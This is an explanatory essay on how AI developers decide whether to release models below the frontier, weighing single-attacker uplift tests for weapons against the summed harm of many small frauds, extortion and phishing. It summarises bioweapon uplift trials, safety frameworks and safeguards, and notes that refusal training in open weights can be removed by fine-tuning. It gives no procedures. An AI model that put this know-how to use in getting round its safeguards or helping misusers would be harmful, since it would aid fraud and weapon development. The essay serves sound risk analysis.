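# Single-actor uplift or summed harm: how to judge the release of AI models below the frontier

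## What a release decision is and which models fall below the frontier

A release decision is an AI developer's choice, after training a model, about who may use it, through what channel and with what protections. For their most capable models, developers now make this choice partly on safety grounds. They test before release whether the model could help somebody do serious harm, and much of the decision then depends on what they count as serious.

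Suppose one model is the most capable its developer has ever built, and testers cannot rule out that it would get one small team past the obstacles that have so far kept them from making a chemical weapon. A second model is much weaker and very cheap. It is useless to someone making a weapon, but it writes fluent, patient, personal messages in dozens of languages, and several thousand people use it to run scams that they would otherwise have run badly or not at all. Developers designed most of their safety testing to catch models like the first, and the second passes. Should it pass, given that each user does fairly little damage but there are so many users?

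Both cases are plausible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shut out a group of criminals in Poipet, Cambodia, in August 2026. The group had been using the chatbot for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls, little of which requires the most capable model.

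### Ways of releasing a model

A model can be released to different degrees. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, sets out seven levels of access. They range from no access for anyone outside the company to letting anyone download the model, along with its code and training data, and use it however they like. Three forms of release matter most for misuse.

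In a hosted app, people use the model through a website or phone application while it runs on computers the developer controls. A programming interface (API) lets customers' own software send requests to those computers, thousands of them if the customer can pay, and customers can build the model into their own products. Some developers also let API customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples the customer supplies. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and anyone can download, run and alter them.

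A developer that offers a model through an app or an API still controls it after release. It can watch for suspicious patterns of use, tighten its filters, cut off a customer or, as a last resort, switch the model off. In Poipet, OpenAI banned the accounts and blocked new registrations. The same month it banned a cluster of Russian accounts that were promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators looking into some AI-written social media posts found a much larger operation, which included copied academic papers and a "sovereignty" index that flattered Russia. Banned users can move to a competitor's model, but the ban delays them, and the developer learns something about how they work.

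A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot see who runs the model or for what, and cannot recall the copies. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can remove the refusals with further training. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a real barrier to casual misusers, but a weak one against people who already have a copy or know where to find one.

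An open-weight developer should therefore take its precautions against misuse before the weights are public. It can give auditors full access or release the model to progressively larger groups, and it can also filter the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material before training can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as adding defenses afterwards, although the model may lose some useful abilities. Filtering works better against weapon-makers than against scammers, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, but a model that never learned to write a convincing letter from a bank would be a poor assistant.

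Before any of these releases, many developers consult a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Zhang, who found twelve developers with such policies in April 2026, describes them as nested if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, the developer must take the measures it attached to that threshold. The developer might offer a model that crosses a lower threshold only to customers whose identity it has checked, and might withhold one that crosses a high threshold from the public altogether, as Anthropic did with Mythos because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

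There are options between those two outcomes. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra was its first to meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model at that level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly with stronger safeguards and keep its full power for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Only a developer that keeps the weights to itself can make this compromise.

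### Models below the frontier

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, and a sub-frontier model is clearly less capable than the best models at that date.

Some models are already below the frontier when they are released. Developers commonly sell a small version of a model alongside the large one, for customers who care more about speed and price. Small versions may still undergo safety testing. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of one of Amazon's lighter models under the company's framework. The relevance of such tests to the scam-writing model depends on what they look for.

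Other models fall below the frontier without changing, because newer models surpass them. If their weights are public, they stay in circulation for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

Another kind is the distilled model, a "student" trained to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because the student needs only the teacher's answers, an outsider with an API account can try to distill a model whose weights are secret. Developers treat this as a security problem. In a notice dated September 30, 2026 on its *Security* page, OpenAI said it had disrupted a coordinated campaign of this sort. Distillation is one of several reasons the model size needed for a given ability keeps shrinking.

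The last group is open-weight models that trail the best closed ones. These groups overlap, since a model can be small, distilled and open-weight at once.

Estimates of how many months open-weight models trail closed ones have fallen. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. By September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, put it at about four months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a common index of capability. By this measure, on December 3, 2026, the strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

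Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, shows how much a sub-frontier model can now do for little money. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word, so $3 buys about 750,000 words of output.

On Amazon's own coding tasks, Ergo worked about 3.5 times as fast as Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model, and cost a tenth as much, averaging $1.41 a task. It also passed fewer tasks, 65.4% against 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) warns that retries and human checking could reduce the savings. They would, but much of the savings would remain. Dividing cost by pass rate gives a little over $2 for each task Ergo passed and between $16 and $17 for Opus 5.5, excluding the cost of human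 checking.

Amazon (2026) published results on many other tests, with Opus 4.8, a closed model of the previous generation, for comparison. The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Test (higher is better) | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own coding tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 | 40.8 |
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 71.3 | 60.1 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 60.1 | 5.7 |
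| GDPval-AA, a test of professional work | 86.2 | 90.8 | 86.5 |

Ergo is far below the frontier on very long tasks. On professional work, the three models score within five points of each other, and Claude Fable 5.2, which led the closed models on Raschka's index, scored 84.4, slightly below Ergo. Writing a believable message to a stranger is surely closer to office work than to days of unattended engineering. If so, a model can be clearly below the frontier overall and still nearly match frontier models on the skills a scammer needs.

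Models below the frontier can also nearly match frontier models in more dangerous skills. Zhang notes that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before release in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical know-how in biology.

"Sub-frontier" therefore describes a model's rank on a given date, not a fixed level of ability. No public closed model reached Ergo's score on the index until June 2026, so by that measure Ergo is more capable than any closed model publicly available in 2025. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that those models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Ergo outscores all of those models and is now free to download. It may not have the same knowledge of biology,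 since Amazon built it for coding and office tasks and the index measures general ability. But the term "sub-frontier" doesn't imply that a model is weak, or that it would have counted as safe eighteen months earlier.

Amazon's license for Ergo, as The Rundown AI summarizes it, lets users run, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model for free, subject to an acceptable use policy, and requires companies with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months to get a separate agreement before they offer it as a service. The acceptable use policy will do little to deter people who intend to commit fraud. Hardware is a more serious obstacle. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would fill about 550 gigabytes even if heavily compressed to four bits each, far more memory than a home computer has. Most people who want Ergo will have to rent machines or buy access from a company that hosts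 it, and hosts other than Amazon could drop Amazon's filters.

### Misuse and the people who commit it

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. In an accident, by contrast, the model fails to work as its developer or user intended, as when a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose. In misalignment, the model itself tends to act against what people intend, for instance by deleting a user's files after she has told it to leave them alone. When a scammer asks for a letter from a fictitious tax office and gets a good one, the model has done what its user wanted. Making models more reliable or more obedient won't prevent this kind of harm and may improve the scammer's letters.

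People who misuse models include specialists and ordinary criminals. Specialists have training, money or an organization behind them, like a state's hackers or a chemist with a laboratory. They could already do considerable harm, and a model matters to them if it gets them past something they find hard. Ordinary criminals, such as the Poipet scammers, commit kinds of crime that existed long before chatbots, and mostly want volume, speed and better grammar from a model.

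The remaining group is ordinary people who would not otherwise have tried, such as a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, or a man who sets a chatbot to harass a former partner because it takes him five minutes. They differ in aim and motivation, rather than skill, from the "novice" in a developer's safety framework, who typically has little expertise and an extreme aim. Their own aims are small, and until the tool arrived they were not motivated enough to act on them.

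They are also the group we know least about. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, but they found little systematic data on how common or severe such harms are. Counting incidents also doesn't identify who would have done the same thing without AI. Not knowing this matters a great deal for cheap models, because lower prices and less effort should, if anything, draw in people who were only weakly motivated.

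Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with a stated baseline. If a swindler gets replies from two in a hundred targets on his own and from five in a hundred with the model's help, the uplift is three more replies per hundred targets.

The baseline is the tools one assumes the swindler would have without the model, such as a search engine, an older model or a script bought from another swindler. Now that anyone can download Ergo, a developer that includes it in the baseline will find little uplift from the next model of similar strength, no matter how much harm people do with the two models together.

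## The single-actor uplift test: what it measures and why developers use it

The swindler's uplift was easy to calculate because the example specified who he was, what he wanted and how well he did on his own. Someone testing a new model has to settle all of this before measuring anything. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift is vague until somebody describes the actor, including his motives and resources.

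A developer that uses a single-actor uplift threshold specifies an actor with a certain skill and budget, an outcome severe enough to count, and a baseline of tools the actor already has. The actor has a chance p₀ of causing that outcome with the baseline tools alone, and a chance p₁ with the model added. The developer restricts the model if p₁ is significantly higher than p₀.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines each of these terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In most of its scenarios, the actor is a lone attacker with $7,500 who has taken at least one college course in the relevant science but has no degree in it. The outcome is an attack with at least 100 casualties, and the baseline is internet access through an ordinary search engine. Experts grade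 attack plans without knowing which ones a model helped to write. Uplift counts as "material" if the model improves the grades by a statistically significant margin of at least a tenth of the scale, both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one.

Uplift can also be expressed as a ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, divide people's performance with the model by their performance without it, so 1 means no uplift and 5 means a fivefold gain. Ratios are easy to compare between studies but don't show how large the risk is. The ratio is 5 whether an attacker's chance of success rises from one in a million to five in a million or from 10% to 50%. If the chance without the model is zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning in itself because the model has turned someone who was not a threat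 into one.

The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic measured the biological uplift from Mythos Preview against the tools of 2023, while Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, compares its model with other open-weight models already available.

### From threat scenario to safeguard

Developers start by describing how an attack might happen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how the large developers in this industry body do this for cyberattacks. They study past attacks, survey specialists and hold workshops, then write scenarios that name the attacker, the technique, the stages and the likely damage. For biology, a scenario might involve a person with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a known virus and release it in a city.

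Next they look for the bottleneck, the step where the attacker would otherwise get stuck, because help matters most there. A would-be attacker has to choose a virus, get materials, produce it, turn it into something that spreads, and avoid arrest, and most people would fail well before the last step. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a think-tank guide, compares the attacker's resources to a ladder and the harmful outcome to a gate at some height. A model can add rungs, but someone who learns from it how to enrich uranium is still far from the gate if he has no centrifuges.

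Nobody can ethically let people attempt that step, so developers test a proxy, a safe task that needs similar skills. They might ask a model exam questions about laboratory problems or have volunteers grow a harmless virus. Results on a proxy may poorly predict results on the real task, especially when people and models work together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking how well results on a proxy predict results on other, similar tasks.

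The developer then compares the results with its threshold. This usually takes judgment, because most thresholds contain a word like "significant" or "meaningful", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to decide for themselves what it means. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether its model Mythos 5 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it treated the model as if it would.

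That decision led to safeguards aimed at the dangerous steps. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones, and controls who can get an exemption. It also pays people who find ways around its protections and guards the weights against theft. Gupta and colleagues report that after their tests found radiological uplift, Amazon trained the model on examples meant to counter it and updated its content filters. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again.

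### Measuring uplift

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a developer can run automatically on every new model, are the easiest way to look for dangerous abilities. For some years these tests could be reassuring, since a model that knew less than a virologist was unlikely to replace one, but they no longer are. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the scores of 13 open-weight models on 100 questions about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, and a score of 31% is better than the median expert's.

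A developer still can't tell from a high score what a person could do with the model. A novice may not know which question to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how good it is. Experts who did this with Mythos 5 told Anthropic that the model made expert research faster and broader, and two biologists rated it at least equal to a knowledgeable specialist. Anthropic also had five three-person teams use the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Red-teaming can reveal abilities that no benchmark covers. But according to Vaccaro and colleagues, red-teamers usually stop once they get the harmful content, and their reports rarely say what the same people could have done with a search engine.

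Researchers make that comparison in controlled trials, randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and measuring how well they do. Vaccaro and colleagues want a third condition, in which the model does the task alone, to find out whether the person contributes anything beyond copying its answers.

Gupta and colleagues ran one of the largest trials, with 527 usable participants across the four kinds of weapon. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model's sampled instructions as expert-level or better, depending on the kind of weapon, yet only the radiological plans met the rule for material uplift. One reason may be that the rule includes a strict statistical correction for making many comparisons at once, which reduces false alarms but makes real effects harder to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against relying on such corrections here, because missing a dangerous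 model is worse than wrongly suspecting a safe one. Since nobody carried out the plans, the experts could only estimate whether they would have worked.

Models can greatly help novices with written and computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 novices, 47 of them with a background in science or engineering, did biology tasks on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus.

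### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

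The researchers gave participants goals but no instruction in how to reach them. Participants had to find a method and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success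 on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean models make success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result surprised people who study the subject. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records to predict it. Hong and colleagues report the forecast as 12% finishing without language models and 27% with them.

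So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the three tasks. The result is still evidence against a very large effect, because the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials to detect is well outside the interval for a typical task. But the finding applies to the models of mid-2025, which even Ergo now outscores.

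The trial provided participants with a laboratory, supplies, hourly pay and a bonus for finishing. An attacker would have to find or build a laboratory and buy materials without attracting attention. But an attacker might also have years rather than eight weeks, friends to ask, and a much stronger motive, whereas the participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help. It is hard to say in which direction these differences would shift the result. The trial also doesn't measure how many people would attempt such a thing, or whether an easier method would tempt more of them, because the researchers chose the task and assigned it to everyone.

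Average results can also be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, half using its own Beam model and half using Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. The median score was zero in both groups, but one person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because nobody worked without a model and because a lone high scorer is the kind of person such a test is meant to find. It better supports the narrower claim that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers, but with only ten people in each group, the evidence for that isn't strong either.

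### Why catastrophes come first

Developers build release decisions around uplift, even though it is hard to measure, mostly because some harms cannot be undone. A bank can refund a defrauded customer, and police can arrest a swindler before he finds his next victim. Fraud also gives banks and developers a steady supply of cases to learn from. But by the time anyone can learn from an epidemic, people are dying and the virus is spreading without further effort from the person who made it.

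A single success is also enough to cause a catastrophe, so defenders have to stop every attempt. Suppose a release raises one group's chance of starting an epidemic that kills a million people from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The group will still almost certainly fail, but the expected number of deaths rises by 900. A developer would need to be very sure of its figures to weigh that increase against even a large number of stolen deposits.

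A developer can also run the test before releasing the model. The test requires a scenario, some volunteers and a few experts, but no forecast of how many customers will be criminals. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall published weights. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposes running large trials about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. If a trial then finds a danger, the developer can tighten its safeguards. The researcher limits this proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

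The test also lets developers release most models. Nearly everything a model can do will help somebody commit some crime, so a developer that withheld every model useful to a swindler would have little to release. A developer that concentrates on a few extreme outcomes can withhold only the models that risk them and let students, small companies and hospitals use the rest.

Finally, the people and money for this work are limited. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Gupta and colleagues had to recruit 46 technical experts and 32 specialists in terrorism, crime and security. Few people can judge whether a plan for making a pathogen would work, so it makes sense to spend their time on the models most likely to help someone make one.

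Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the company ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials, because the model was less capable than others it had already assessed. The company still applied the safeguards it uses for models that might help with known weapons. The lighter testing is reasonable for this purpose, since a model that is weaker at the relevant tasks should give a particular attacker no more help than a stronger one. It is much less reasonable for fraud, where a weaker model may do more total harm if it is cheap enough for many more people to use.

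### What a pass assumes

These are good reasons to test for catastrophes first. But to release a model because it passed, a developer must also assume that a model which gives no single actor dangerous help is safe however many people use it. Safety frameworks seldom state this assumption. The Frontier Model Forum comes close to stating it when it lists, among its open questions, how to treat uplift that is small for each novice but adds up across a population of attackers.

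The premise is nearly true for pathogens. If a thousand people use a model to get a little further towards making a virus and all of them still fail, there is no epidemic. The number of people still matters, because more attempts mean more chances that one succeeds. But as long as nobody gets past the bottleneck, their combined attempts do very little harm. The test examines that bottleneck. A developer can describe the attacker, identify the step that stops them, and measure whether the model gets them past it.

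Extortion with fake nude images is different. Suppose a man copies a woman's photograph from her social media page, uses an image generator to make a nude version, and threatens to send it to her family unless she pays him $300. She may pay, and pay again when he demands more. She may stop going to work, or try to kill herself.

We can apply the same test to the image generator. The man needs no special skill and faces no difficult step. The harm to one woman, however serious, is far below 100 casualties. It is also far below Anthropic's examples of catastrophic risk for regulatory purposes, which are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the baseline includes older image tools, a controlled trial would probably find almost no uplift, because people in both groups would have a usable picture within the hour.

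Yet the new generator could lead to far more extortion. If it is free, runs on a phone and takes one minute instead of the forty that older tools took, men who would not have bothered before may try it. A controlled trial would miss this effect because every participant makes the picture when the researchers ask.

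## Summed harm: how small harms add up across a population

Summed harm is the total harm that a release adds across all of a model's users and their victims, including individually small harms. To estimate it, a developer has to study a population of users, most of whom do nothing wrong, instead of a single determined attacker.

In epidemiology, a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a condition than a small number at high risk. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose 2001, first published in 1985) separates the question of why one patient falls ill from the question of why an illness is common, and uses Down's syndrome as one example. In the data it used, the risk for mothers over 45 was 34.6 per 1,000 births, about fifty times the risk for mothers under 30. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, so they had 51% of the babies with the syndrome, while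 mothers aged 40 and over had only 13% of them.

Rose described a "prevention paradox", in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part. Most people who wear a seat belt today would have got home safely without it. Likewise, a restriction on a popular model could prevent thousands of frauds while making a visible difference to almost no users.

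Rose also explained why comparing individuals can fail to reveal a cause. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared lung cancer patients with healthy people would conclude that the disease was genetic, because both groups would smoke the same amount. For the same reason, researchers would have to compare places or years with different access to image generators to measure the effect of these tools as a whole on extortion.

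The analogy is limited because Rose was adding up cases of one condition, which he could simply count. A stolen deposit and an epidemic are different kinds of harm, so comparing them requires a common measure, such as money.

### Estimating the sum

A simple formula for the harm that a release adds in a year is:

added harm = N × m × (a₁ × s₁ − a₀ × s₀) × L

*N* is the number of people with access to the model and *m* is the misuse rate, the share who use it to do harm, so *N* times *m* is the number of misusers. Each misuser makes *a* attempts a year, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L* is the victim's average loss per success. The subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means without it, so the bracket gives the extra successes per misuser each year.

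In an example with invented figures, a cheap model has 100 million users, and one in 10,000 of them uses it for fraud, for a total of 10,000 fraudsters. Each sends 1,000 fraudulent messages a year with the model and would send 100 without it. Either way, one message in 1,000 succeeds and costs the victim $2,000.

The model raises each fraudster's successes from 0.1 to 1 a year, which adds 0.9 victims and $1,800 in losses. Together, the fraudsters find 9,000 more victims a year, who lose $18 million.

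In this example, the model doesn't make anyone's scam messages more convincing. If testers had volunteers write one scam message with the model and one without, the two would work equally well, and the uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues use would be 1, meaning no uplift. The fraudsters' total takings would still rise tenfold, from $2 million to $20 million.

The baseline figures describe what the same people would have done without the model, so a₀ is zero for someone who would never have tried. Suppose another 10,000 people take up fraud because the model makes it easy. Each adds one victim a year instead of 0.9, so the newcomers add $20 million and the total reaches $38 million.

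*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) attempts a calculation of this kind with real crimes. It models nine types of cyberattack, from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs. For each type, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage, and combines these into an expected annual loss. It calls growth in the number of attacks "volume uplift" and growth in the chance that an attack succeeds "efficacy uplift". The original 10,000 fraudsters have a volume uplift of 10 and an efficacy uplift of 1.

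None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across all nine types. The AI systems of late 2025 raised expected losses proportionally most for the amateur's invoice fraud. In the ransomware scenarios, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, AI increased the number of attackers targeting small firms but hardly changed the number targeting large ones. One would expect this pattern if AI mainly multiplied small crimes.

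These results are weak evidence, though. Murray and colleagues had nine human experts estimate the effect of AI on one type of attack, and used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate the experts for the other eight types. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. That may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity has no fixed upper limit. The disagreement still makes summed harm hard to estimate, because it depends heavily on these quantities. They are hard to measure because criminals don't report how many of them there are, and firms often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations.

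Even the average loss is hard to measure. Murray and colleagues warn that the damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. If 999 victims lose $1,000 each and one loses $1 million, the average is about $2,000. But a researcher who interviewed 100 of them at random would have a 90% chance of missing the person who lost $1 million, and would then estimate the average at $1,000, about half its true value.

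### Comparing the sum with a catastrophe

Now suppose that releasing a frontier model brings a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $200 billion. Multiplying the probability by the cost gives an expected loss of $20 million a year. (The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh lists this product among four common meanings of the word "risk" in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024).)

The two releases have similar expected harms, $18 million and $20 million. A developer with a single-actor uplift threshold would restrict the frontier model if its tests detected the danger, but it would release the cheap model because no single user comes close to causing severe harm with it.

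But the comparison depends heavily on the misuse rate:

| Misuse rate | Fraudsters | Added harm per year | Compared with the catastrophe's $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | $1.8 million | about a tenth |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $18 million | slightly less |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | $180 million | nine times as much |

Before release, a developer could easily be wrong about the misuse rate by a factor of ten. It could be just as wrong about the chance of catastrophe, which would put the expected loss anywhere from $2 million to $200 million. If both estimates are off by that much, the cheap model could be ninety times as harmful as the frontier model or less than a hundredth as harmful.

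With uncertainty this large, the formula can't show which release is worse. It does show that a developer has no grounds for assuming the summed harm is negligible, and that the number most worth finding out is the share of users who are fraudsters. A developer that hosts its model can investigate that share after release. If it examined 100,000 accounts at random and its investigators could recognize fraudsters, it would expect to find about ten at the middle rate in the table and about a hundred at the highest. Nobody can check a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe this way, because a century without one would be almost certain whether the estimate was right or ten times too high.

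Two models can also have the same expected loss but pose very different risks. The fraud happens every year, whereas the catastrophe almost certainly won't happen in any given year but would be ruinous if it did. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds some amount. The chance of harm above $1 billion is practically zero for the cheap model and 1 in 10,000 for the frontier model. Whether a near-certain loss of $18 million should weigh as much as a small chance of disaster is partly a moral question.

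Small harms from prevention add up in the same way. Rose cites a trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 a year. If safeguards on the cheap model cost each of its 100 million users 20 cents a year in refused requests and wasted time, they would lose $20 million in total, slightly more than the $18 million that the model adds to fraud losses.

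### Many offenders or many victims

In the example, 10,000 fraudsters each send 900 extra messages, for a total of 9 million. One person with an automated system could send all 9 million and find the same 9,000 victims. People describe both as harm "at scale", and the formula gives $18 million for both, but a developer would have to respond to them quite differently.

A single-actor test could catch the lone operator if the developer lowered its threshold. The developer could ask whether one user could cause $10 million of damage by contacting millions of people, rather than a billion dollars of damage. Lowering the threshold doesn't work for 10,000 small fraudsters, because a threshold low enough to count someone who adds $1,800 in losses would flag nearly every useful model.

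The lone operator is also easier to stop than the small fraudsters. A developer that hosts the model can do it by closing a few accounts, much as OpenAI shut out the scammers in Poipet. But if the developer bans 100 of the 10,000 small fraudsters, 99% of the harm continues.

The lone operator's harm is also much less predictable than the small fraudsters'. If a population of 100 million contains one such operator on average, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it contains none and about a one-in-four chance that it contains two or more. The number of small fraudsters would vary by only about 1% by chance, so a developer that knew the misuse rate could forecast their total quite well.

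Real crime mixes the two, since many fraudsters each contact many people. Murray and colleagues therefore distinguish a campaign, which may reach thousands of potential targets, from an attack, which has one target. Anyone using the formula has to use one of these units throughout. If one message in 1,000 succeeds, a campaign of 1,000 messages produces one victim on average. Counting each message as an attempt but applying the campaign's rate of one victim per attempt would overstate the harm a thousandfold.

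### When harms do not simply add up

The formula treats the nine-thousandth victim the same as the first. That is reasonable when crime changes only slightly, but a popular model may change it enough to affect how much is left to steal, how well people defend themselves and who commits the crimes.

Summed harm can saturate, as in phishing, where criminals use fake messages and websites to get people's passwords and then their money. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to fishing in waters open to everyone. The pool of money that phishers can steal is limited and refills slowly, and people who have lost money once guard the rest more carefully. More effort brings in more money at first, but past a certain point it depletes the pool so badly that total takings fall.

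Independent phishers continue past that point, though a single criminal who controlled all phishing would stop before it. Each of them gains by sending more messages as long as phishing pays better than the other work open to him, so an hour of phishing costs him mainly what he could have earned doing something else.

Cheaper tools can therefore reduce the total amount stolen. Suppose that when phishers put in a total effort of E, they take 10E − E² million dollars a year. This equation is invented, but it has the shape that Herley and Florêncio describe. The average return on a unit of effort is 10 − E million dollars, and new phishers join until that return falls to the cost of a unit.

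If a new tool cuts the cost of a unit of effort from 8 to 6 when there are few phishers, effort rises from 2 to 4 and takings rise by half, from $16 million to $24 million. If the cost later falls by the same amount, from 4 to 2, when there are many phishers, effort rises from 6 to 8 but takings drop by a third, from $24 million to $16 million.

Herley and Florêncio thought that phishing had already reached the crowded stage, so the flood of fake messages was a sign of poor returns. According to Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, they put the average phisher's income at hundreds of dollars a year. Their evidence, mostly indirect, included a 2007 statement by PayPal's head of security that phishing wasn't among the company's top five loss threats, and their own estimate that public figures overstated phishing losses by as much as fifty times.

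This is a serious objection to simply multiplying messages by victims, at least for familiar frauds, but it is weaker for new ones. A model that writes well in a language phishers used to ignore gives them new people to target. The analysis also covers only stolen money. It leaves out the time people waste on fake messages and the money they spend filtering them, both of which keep growing with volume. Some other harms don't saturate, because a teenager can make a fake nude of a classmate however many other teenagers have done the same.

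Defenders also adapt. If banks and phone companies respond to the 10,000 fraudsters with better filters, and the chance that a message succeeds falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, each fraudster finds 0.2 victims a year instead of 1. The added loss falls from $18 million to $2 million. But if the filters cost $16 million a year, the model's total cost to society is still $18 million.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. At low levels of investment, growth on both sides tends to help attackers, who find the gaps defenders have left. At high levels, it tends to help defenders, who eventually leave few gaps. In the paper's example, a wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can walk around the half-wall.

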